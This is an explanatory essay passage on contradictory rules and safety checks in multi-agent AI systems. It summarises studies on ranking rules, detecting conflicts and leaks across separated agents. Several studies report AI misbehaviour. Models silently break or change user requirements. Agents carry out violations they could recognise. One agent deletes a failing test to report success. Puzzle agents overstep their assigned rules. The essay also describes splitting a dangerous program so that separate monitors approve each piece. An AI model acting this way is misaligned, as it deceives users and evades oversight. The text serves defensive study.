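No answer can satisfy both rules of a pair, so the percentages in the last two rows of the table mean that 60% of the answers about animals and 36% of those with linked sentences satisfied neither. A model that had picked one rule and followed it would have satisfied that one. Vasileva suggests that models keep to the rule that took more planning, but each result rests on three prompts, and she says both need replication.

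In most of the 444 prompts, the contradiction was spread over many rules. On these prompts, the models followed easy rules, such as avoiding a particular word, 90% to 100% of the time, and hard rules, such as writing an exact number of words, 2% to 7% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean they prioritized the easy rules. They were also bad at exact word counts when the rules were compatible, so they may have missed the counts without noticing the contradiction.

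### Ranking the rules

A ranking determines in advance which rule takes priority. From the outputs that satisfy the top rule, the system picks those that come closest to satisfying the next one, and so on down the list. If the shop ranks its length rules in the order 3, 1, 2, the result is 100 words of return terms and no safety notice.

Giving an agent the last turn differs from ranking its rule first. If agent 3 goes last, the e-mail has the right length, but rules 1 and 2 each lose half their words. A ranking would have satisfied one of them in full. But a ranking also doesn't account for the size of a violation, so it would delete the entire notice rather than let the e-mail run to 101 words.

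*Springdrift* (2026) describes software for running language-model agents. Its safety component checks eight rules in a fixed order, and the first one that applies determines the verdict. A conflict in the most serious category blocks the action, regardless of the later rules, and the software notifies the operator. Milder conflicts send the output back for revision. If no rule applies, the output goes through. The software also records which rules led to each verdict, so the operator can see why an action failed.

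Language models have trouble following long rankings of instructions. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces 853 tasks in which numbered labels show which instruction overrides which. In the programming half, a model receives 12 style instructions with up to 12 priority levels. One might require indenting with two spaces, another with four, and a third with tabs. The model has to write a working program that follows the highest-ranked instruction in each conflict. The other half adds conflicts to instructions from the AGENTIF collection, with up to seven levels.

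The best models succeeded less than half the time, with GPT-5.4 at about 40%. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Part of the difficulty was unrelated to ranking, because an answer counted only if it obeyed every instruction still in force, an average of 12.8 in the second half. But accuracy also fell as the researchers added priority levels, and they had designed the programming tasks so that the number of instructions in force could stay the same. Changing the format of the labels without changing the ranking lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%.

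The shop may not need its model to do this. Zhang and colleagues scored the answers with a program that compares the labels within each group of conflicting instructions and finds the winner. A developer who knows which instructions conflict could run the same comparison beforehand and delete the losers, so that the model never receives them.

Someone still has to notice when a ranking is missing, and *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) assigns this to two language-model agents. One invents challenging requests and replies to stress-test a set of rules. The other rewrites the rules or adds rules about them, such as a definition or an order of priority. This shifts the decision about which rule should win to before the system answers a customer, when people can review it.

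### Finding the rules that clash

To find out which of its ten rules conflict, the shop can look for a minimal conflicting group, which is a set of rules that no output can satisfy together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest compatible. The shop sets aside one rule at a time and puts it back only if the remaining rules are compatible without it. After ten tests, the rules that remain form a minimal conflicting group.

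The three length rules are such a group, and comparing pairs would not reveal the conflict because every pair is compatible. By Helly's theorem, checking every group of three is always enough for convex sets in a plane. In general, the groups must have one more member than the number of dimensions, so the theorem helps little with e-mails, which take far more than two numbers to describe.

Each test also needs a way to detect contradictions between rules. For word counts, arithmetic is enough. For most other rules, the shop could only have a model try to write an acceptable e-mail, and a failed attempt is weak evidence that the rules conflict. In the revision experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the weaker models failed on many cases that had known solutions.

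*SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) merges instruction packages that different people wrote for the same agent, using language models to read the instructions and find conflicts. It splits each package into single instructions, notes when each one applies, and compares pairs that seem likely to conflict. If two instructions require incompatible actions, it limits each to its own situation where possible, and otherwise ranks one above the other.

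Limiting the situations in which a rule applies is often the better repair, because it keeps both rules. In one of their examples, one package recommends an add-on library for editing spreadsheets, and another allows only Python's standard library for auditing them. The instructions look contradictory until the system records that editing and auditing are different stages of the work. Likewise, the shop could keep a rule that refund e-mails name the customer's bank account, but apply it only to messages she must log in to read and add a matching exception to the privacy rule.

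On three collections of agent tasks, the merged instructions raised success by 3.8 to 4.8 percentage points compared with asking a model to rewrite, criticise and revise the packages. Conflicts were still hard to detect. Huang and colleagues compared only instructions of the same type that applied in overlapping situations, and missed 24 incompatible pairs in a sample checked by people. A second look at doubtful pairs recovered 14 of them. Because the system compares instructions in pairs, it would classify the three length rules as compatible.

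### The least bad draft as a starting point

A system can look for the draft with the smallest total violation, as in a penalty sum, instead of choosing a rule to drop. *AMEND* (Wang, 2026), which rewrites abusive comments in civil language, uses such a draft without sending it. Three agents with different instructions propose rewrites, and three critics score each one from 0 to 1 for toxicity, preservation of meaning and fluency. The system picks the rewrite with the best weighted sum of all three scores among those that score at least 0.72 for meaning and 0.70 for fluency.

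If no rewrite passes, the system accepts none of them. It adds up how far each falls short of the two thresholds and records the one with the smallest total as a target for repair. A rewrite with 0.60 for meaning and 0.95 for fluency falls short by 0.12. One with 0.70 and 0.65 falls short by 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, so the system would record the second. The system uses this total only to choose where to resume work and relies on the thresholds to decide whether to accept a rewrite, whereas the penalty-weighted model uses a penalty for both.

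The protection covers only the rules that have thresholds, and toxicity has no threshold. A rewrite with a toxicity of 0.78 passes if it scores high for meaning and fluency, but a polite one that scores 0.70 for meaning does not. The system then tries once to repair any remaining toxic phrases, but it may fail. In Wang's main test, about 12% of the final texts still contained a word from a list of toxic terms.

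Wang's earlier version allowed up to three rounds of rewriting and stopped 22 of 300 runs because it detected a cycle. In one case Wang describes, toxicity rose from 0.08 after one round to 0.78 after the next. Nobody had shown that these comments could not be rewritten acceptably, so a cycle is a reason to stop and investigate, but it does not prove that the rules conflict.

### Telling someone

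When rules contradict each other, the most useful response is often to say so. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this. They wrote 100 requests for things like e-mails, travel plans and reviews, each with several requirements, then added requirements that conflict with the originals. One request is for an e-mail with exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

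When the researchers asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, the best models were good at detecting it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% on F1, which penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms. Random guessing scores about 50%. Conflicts between different kinds of requirement were harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% on conflicts within one kind, such as two clashing length limits, but 74.6% on conflicts between kinds, such as a required phrase that clashed with a required style.

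When the same models were simply given the request, they usually didn't mention the conflicts. With one or two conflicts present, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned them most often, in 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and stating the resolution it chose in 9%.

The gap between noticing a conflict and reporting it is a reason to have a separate agent check for conflicts, or at least to ask about them in a separate question. A model that only checks whether the rules conflict has no e-mail to finish. The shop could run this check when it draws up its rules, and again whenever a customer's request adds new ones. In He and colleagues' test, the person making the request had caused the conflict and could resolve it. A customer can't resolve a contradiction between two of the shop's own rules, so that report has to go to the staff.

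Newer models seem to report conflicts more readily, though not all do. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each, with a simulated user who could answer questions. When the user's requirements could not all be met, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered a workable alternative, with exceptions among the smaller ones. Qwen models more often broke or changed a requirement without making that clear, and Google's models did so more often still. A language model classified these behaviours. When at least two of the three human annotators agreed on a label, the model chose the same one in 83.5% of cases.

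Stopping is harder for agents that use tools. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that several models had solved and removed the tools that all the successful attempts had used. Of the 283 resulting tasks that people checked, 94.7% were impossible with the remaining tools. The obstacle is a missing tool rather than a clash of rules, but the agent faces a similar decision. The researchers instructed the agent to judge first whether the task was feasible and, if a tool was missing, to stop and say so.

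GPT-5.5 wrongly carried on in 23.5% of the impossible tasks, the lowest rate among the nine models in the main comparison, while the small Qwen3.5-9B did so in 73.9%. Carrying on until the task failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early. The models best at solving the original, solvable tasks were not the best at recognising impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the solvable tasks but carried on in 54.6% of the impossible ones.

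Dividing the work reduced these errors considerably. In the team version, one model plans the task and another carries it out.

| Model | Wrongly continues alone | Wrongly continues as planner in a team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner exposes missing tools early because it has to list the tools a task requires before any agent uses one. The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of model to carry out the plan. This is one of the few results in which separate roles clearly improve an agent's behaviour.

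The size of the improvement is hard to judge, however, because the researchers ran the teams only on impossible tasks. A planner that always said "stop" would have scored perfectly. The two models that were worst at stopping on their own became the best planners, which is suspicious because they may have started to stop too often. A shop that copied the Qwen team might see it stop on almost every e-mail it cannot write, but also on many that it could.

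## Violations that separate agents cannot see

Every checker and repair agent discussed so far reads the whole draft, as Scofield's theorem assumes. But organisations often divide information as well as rules. One agent may have access to staff records and another to the mail server, and neither sees what the other is doing. Each can then correctly approve its own part of a task that, as a whole, breaks a rule.

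### Safe parts and forbidden combinations

Suppose a company lets one agent read salary data to prepare budgets and another send mail outside the company to answer customers. The company forbids only tasks in which the first agent reads salaries and the second writes to an outsider.

| | No outside mail | Outside mail |
|---|---|---|
| **No salary data read** | allowed | allowed |
| **Salary data read** | allowed | forbidden |

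Suppose each agent has its own checker, which has access only to that agent's actions. One checker permits a set *B*₁ of reading actions, and the other permits a set *B*₂ of mailing actions. Together they allow the *product* *B*₁ × *B*₂, which contains every pairing of an action in *B*₁ with an action in *B*₂. The lower left cell of the table is allowed only if *B*₁ includes reading salaries, and the upper right cell only if *B*₂ includes outside mail, so allowing both cells also allows the forbidden one, which combines the two actions. The checkers must either allow this combination or ban one of the two actions altogether, which also blocks a harmless task.

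The set of acceptable combinations still exists, but it can't be reduced to a separate list of allowed actions for each agent, and checkers that each see only one agent's action can enforce only such lists. To prevent every violation, they must also block some acceptable combinations, and the loss grows with the number of agents. If ten agents can each either act or not, and the only rule is that they must not all act, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations are acceptable. Separate checkers can rule out the forbidden one only by banning at least one agent from acting, which leaves at most 512 combinations.

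Limits on a total have the same problem. If separate agents write the return terms and the safety notice without seeing each other's text, the shop can keep the e-mail within 100 words by allowing each agent 50. This always keeps the e-mail within the limit, but it rules out an acceptable e-mail with 80 words of terms and a 20-word notice.

An agent needs to see the other parts of the task but doesn't need to control them. For example, if the mail agent can look up whether the task has already read salary data, it can refuse in exactly that case.

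### Two theorems about teams

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models capabilities as combining according to fixed dependencies. For example, one dependency might give capability *f* to any agent that has both *u*₁ and *u*₂. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is the set itself plus everything an agent can gain by applying the dependencies until they yield nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

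Two safe sets can have an unsafe union (Theorem 9.2). The smallest case has those three capabilities and that one dependency, with *f* forbidden. An agent with only *u*₁ cannot reach *f*, and neither can an agent with only *u*₂, but the two agents together can. In the company, *u*₁ would be reading salaries, *u*₂ sending mail outside, and *f* leaking salaries.

Safe agents can form an unsafe team only if some dependency needs more than one capability at once (an "and" dependency). If every dependency needed only one, a team that pooled its capabilities could reach only what some member could already reach alone. Spera found "and" dependencies in 42.6% of recorded tool-using tasks from two public collections, although most of these dependencies presumably lead to nothing forbidden.

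Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Security researchers, for example, have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions. The paper also proves, in Theorem 11.2, that a team of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, such as {*u*₁, *u*₂}. A program can therefore check any one team by pooling its capabilities and computing the closure, which takes time proportional to the size of the system.

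A program can quickly check whether a given set of capabilities is minimal and unsafe. It computes the closure of the set, and then the closure again with each capability left out in turn, so a set of 20 capabilities takes 21 computations. Another of Spera's theorems makes this joint check look harder than it is. It states that the problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no efficient method is likely to exist. Listing every minimal unsafe set can still take very long, because there may be exponentially many.

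Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a similar result for agents that exchange messages. For each number *k*, they define an agent α*ₖ* that sends *k* to its partner, and an agent β*ₖ* that runs a dangerous program if it receives *k* and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone because α*ₖ* never runs a program and β*ₖ* never receives a message. A team of α*ᵢ* and β*ⱼ* is dangerous exactly when *i* = *j*.

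It follows that no list of approved agents can classify every pair correctly. Suppose a pair were safe exactly when both its members were on the list. Since α₁ and β₂ are safe together, and so are α₂ and β₁, all four must be on the list. Then α₁ and β₁ would also count as a safe pair, but that pair is dangerous. As in the salary example, the safe combinations do not form a product.

A cautious list of approved agents is still possible under the proof. For example, a company could approve only agents that never run a program in response to a message. This would exclude every β*ₖ*, including those whose partners would never send the wrong number, so the company would reject some safe teams but admit none of the dangerous ones.

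Franco and Gershenson also show how agents can run a dangerous program in pieces. One agent runs a program that encodes an input, and another runs a program that decodes the result and finishes the computation. Neither program behaves exactly like the dangerous one, so separate monitors would approve both, even if each monitor could recognise the dangerous program perfectly. (This uses a narrow definition of danger, under which a program counts only if it matches a known dangerous program on every input. A human reviewer might well object to the decoding program by itself.)

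Neither paper rules out a checker that sees the joint state. Franco and Gershenson write that a monitor reading every agent's context would turn the problem of divided programs into that of monitoring one agent. They also prove that if memory, message sizes and running times have fixed limits, simulating the whole system shows whether it is safe, though this may take far too long. If each agent's memory has four slots with ten possible contents each, one agent has up to 10,000 states and three agents have up to a trillion. A joint view is necessary for some rules, but it does not make every rule easy to check. The salary rule is easy because it depends on only two facts.

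### Harmless answers that reveal a secret

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested language-model agents that each held one table of data. In their example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another lists purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. Each will answer a harmless question about its own table. Someone who combines the answers can learn that John bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infer that he is probably worried about his heart.

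In 119 scenarios, another language model questioned the agents one at a time. In some scenarios the combined answers revealed something private, and in others they served a harmless purpose. The researchers gave the questioner a correct plan in advance, so the results are closer to a worst case than to what a casual attacker would achieve. They compared three defences.

| Defence | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
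|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons step by step | 31–39% for two of three models | 64–76% |
| Each agent also guesses what the questioner knows and wants | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Agents share their records of past questions, and any one can veto an answer | 86–90% | 66–70% |

In the second defence, agents did not know what the others had revealed. They still blocked most leaks, but they also refused many harmless requests. The third defence introduced shared records and the veto together. Its agents blocked almost as many leaks and completed more of the harmless tasks, but the totals don't show how much each change contributed.

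Limiting how much each agent reveals does not solve the problem either. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that a chain of agents can leak far more than their individual limits suggest. As an extreme example, suppose one agent publishes a large random number and another publishes the sum of that number and a salary. Each figure alone reveals practically nothing about the salary, but subtracting the first from the second gives it exactly. According to the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), leaks that come from combining outputs are the kind that step-by-step controls address least.

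The shop's own checkers have this weakness across a series of e-mails. Each checker reads a whole e-mail, but if it reads only that e-mail, it cannot detect what earlier ones disclosed.

### Agents that know only their own department

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies the same problem inside companies. In its main example, a research department is working on a secret project called Titan. The department's agent notes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module. The marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, reads the log and announces the fix in an e-mail. Only the research department's records show that the name Titan is confidential.

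Wu and Gong call this a *context-fragmented violation*. Each action looks permissible to the agent that takes it, but the sequence breaks one of the organisation's rules. They prove that no check based on one agent's information can reliably detect such a violation. In a second company, Titan could be a public product while the marketing agent sees exactly the same information. A check that uses only that information must give the same verdict in both companies, so it is wrong in one of them.

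They then gave eight language models 200 simulated workflows, of which 160 led to a violation and 40 were legitimate. The workflows involved 17 agents in seven departments, and each agent knew only its own department's rules. In a second measurement, software that could query other departments' records checked each action before it took effect.

| Model | Violations without the check | Violations with the check |
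|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.5% | 5.0% |

A rule-based program with access to all departments' data agreed with the correct labels in 98.5% of the 200 cases. This shows that the full set of facts is enough to settle these cases. The result is weaker evidence about real companies, because Wu and Gong wrote the workflows, the labels and the program's nine rules.

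The missing facts cannot explain why the models differ so much, since all eight had the same partial view. They may not explain most of the violations either. In another test, GPT-5.4 judged single actions without any information from other departments. It caught 74% of the violations and objected to none of the 40 legitimate workflows, yet as an agent it carried out 84% of the violations. In most cases, then, the action itself must have contained enough clues, and the agents went ahead anyway. The clearest exceptions were 20 cases in which an agent could infer a secret by combining innocuous data. GPT-5.4 caught none of these as a judge, so they fit the definition best.

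A single agent can have the same blind spot. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, named "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see. Nothing the assistant can see reveals this, so it shares all three files.

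Five models each faced 60 such cases and committed a violation in 90% to 98% of them. Their instructions told them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the rate. When Wu and Gong added the company's general rules to the prompt, but not the facts about particular files and people, the overall rate fell from 95.3% to 40.7%, though it stayed at 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. A program with access to those facts judged 93% of the recorded runs correctly, compared with 69% for a filter that saw only the visible content. So giving all the rules to one model does not ensure a joint view, because the model also needs the facts to which the rules apply.

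### Rules that weaken along the way

An agent may also lose track of a rule that it or another agent was given. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this *constraint drift*. Suppose a user forbids a team of programming agents to delete files outside the login module. If one agent summarises the task for the next as "clean up irrelevant files", the prohibition is lost, and the next agent can delete a needed file while following its instructions.

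Li and colleagues describe several other ways in which a rule can lose its force:

- an agent with permission to read a file passes on a task that involves editing it;
- a secret enters an internal message or a request to an outside tool, although the final answer doesn't contain it;
- a log records that an agent deleted a file, but not who authorised it;
- an agent deletes a failing test so that it can report success.

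Small losses add up over a long chain of handovers. If each handover preserved a rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, the rule would survive ten handovers only about 60% of the time.

Confidential facts can lose their identifying details in the same way. Wu and Gong describe how successive summaries could turn "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" into "Improved login security". The final sentence still comes from the secret project, but a filter that searches for the project's name will miss it. They therefore attach the restriction to the information's source rather than its wording, so every summary inherits it. However, a summary may remain restricted even after the sensitive part is gone.

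In a position paper, Li and colleagues propose keeping the rules in a shared, digitally signed record. Before every critical action, software would check that the agent is using the current version, that its permission covers the action, and that no rule forbids it. They also want training to choose only among courses of action that pass these checks, instead of treating essential rules as penalties that success can outweigh. If every critical action goes through the check and every rule has a correct automatic test, then each action that goes ahead obeys the rules in force. A ban on editing certain files could be tested automatically, but the shop still has no such test for medical advice.

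### A logic puzzle with divided rules

When agents share a record but divide the rules, they may solve a problem by ignoring the division. In *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning* (July 2026), Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir tested this with a puzzle about four houses. The solver has to work out each house's colour and its resident's name, pet and drink. Every agent knew a few starting facts. One agent also had rules about things that belong together, such as that Alice lives in the red house. Another had rules about neighbours, and a third had exclusions, such as that David does not live in the first house.

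A language model acted as planner and decided which agent to ask next. The agents recorded the remaining possibilities in a shared memory. The researchers then checked each move against the rules of the agent that made it.

| Agents | Result | Rounds, and rounds with progress | Moves that the agent's own rules justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, rules in plain English | solved | 48, 13 | 88.9% |
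| Language models, rules in logical notation | solved | 40, 14 | 81.0% |
| Logic programs | stalled | 31, 5 | 100% |

The language models solved the puzzle, but they ruled out possibilities that their own rules did not exclude. They did this four times with plain English and twelve times with logical notation. The logic programs never did, and the planner kept sending them unproductive questions. Osama and colleagues suggest that the language models succeeded partly because they overstepped their roles.

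Yet the agents can solve this puzzle without breaking a rule. Bob is known to live in house 2 and Carol in house 3, so the exclusion agent's rule puts David in house 4 and Alice in house 1. The agent with the matching rules can then mark house 1 as red. Bob's house is blue, and the neighbour agent's rules put the green house directly to its right, so house 3 is green and house 4 must be yellow. The neighbour agent's rules also put the dog next door to Bob. House 1 has a bird, so the dog is in house 3. The exclusion agent's rules keep the fish out of the yellow house, so the fish is in house 2 and the cat is in house 4. The drinks can be worked out in a similar way. Each step uses one agent's rules, the shared record and the fact that no two houses share a value.

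The stall was therefore a failure of planning, as Osama and colleagues also conclude, and not an unavoidable result of dividing the rules. When they added checks on the planner's steps and a review of its plans, the logic programs reached the correct solution. The experiment is a single small puzzle, and the main comparison describes one run for each kind of agent. It still shows why a developer who divides rules should check the agents' individual moves, because some moves were unjustified and nobody could have detected this from the correct final answer.

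### Restoring the joint view

A company can enforce rules about combinations that separate checkers miss if all its agents write to a shared record or if one checker inspects the whole system. But the company may have separated the information for good reasons. A checker that reads everything puts salaries, secret projects and customers' health problems in one place, where a single break-in could expose them all. If the checker fails, it either stops every agent or lets every action through.

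Wu and Gong's software for separate departments reduces the loss of privacy by leaving the data where it is. Each piece of information carries a label that points to its source. Before the marketing agent sends its e-mail, its checker queries the research department's checker about whether the information may leave the company, and receives only a yes or no. Each answer reveals at most one bit, but 100 answers can reveal up to 100 bits, and the marketing department can infer from a single "no" about Titan that the project is sensitive. For questions about quantity, the departments can use encryption that reveals only a total. The number of restricted items among 100 reveals at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

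The check takes about a tenth of a second per action, mostly to work out which records a text refers to. It caught 96% of the violations in the 200 workflows, but its reported precision and recall imply that it also blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate workflows. The 24 professionals in a user study expected it to block fewer than 2% of legitimate actions. The design assumes that agents are honest, and someone who stole a department's signing key could forge its labels.

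A joint checker can also miss violations when its records are incomplete. In their study of single agents, Wu and Gong deleted random entries from the program's data about people and documents. With complete data, the program caught every violation in this test. With a tenth of the entries missing it caught 87% on average, and with half missing it caught 52%. Deleting only the best-connected outside contact lowered the rate by 23 percentage points.

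How much information a checker needs depends on the rule. To enforce the salary rule, it only has to detect whether a task has read salary data and whether it is about to send mail outside. It doesn't have to read the salaries or the mail. To protect John, it would need information about which purchases suggest an illness, what the other agents have already disclosed, and perhaps what the questioner knew beforehand.
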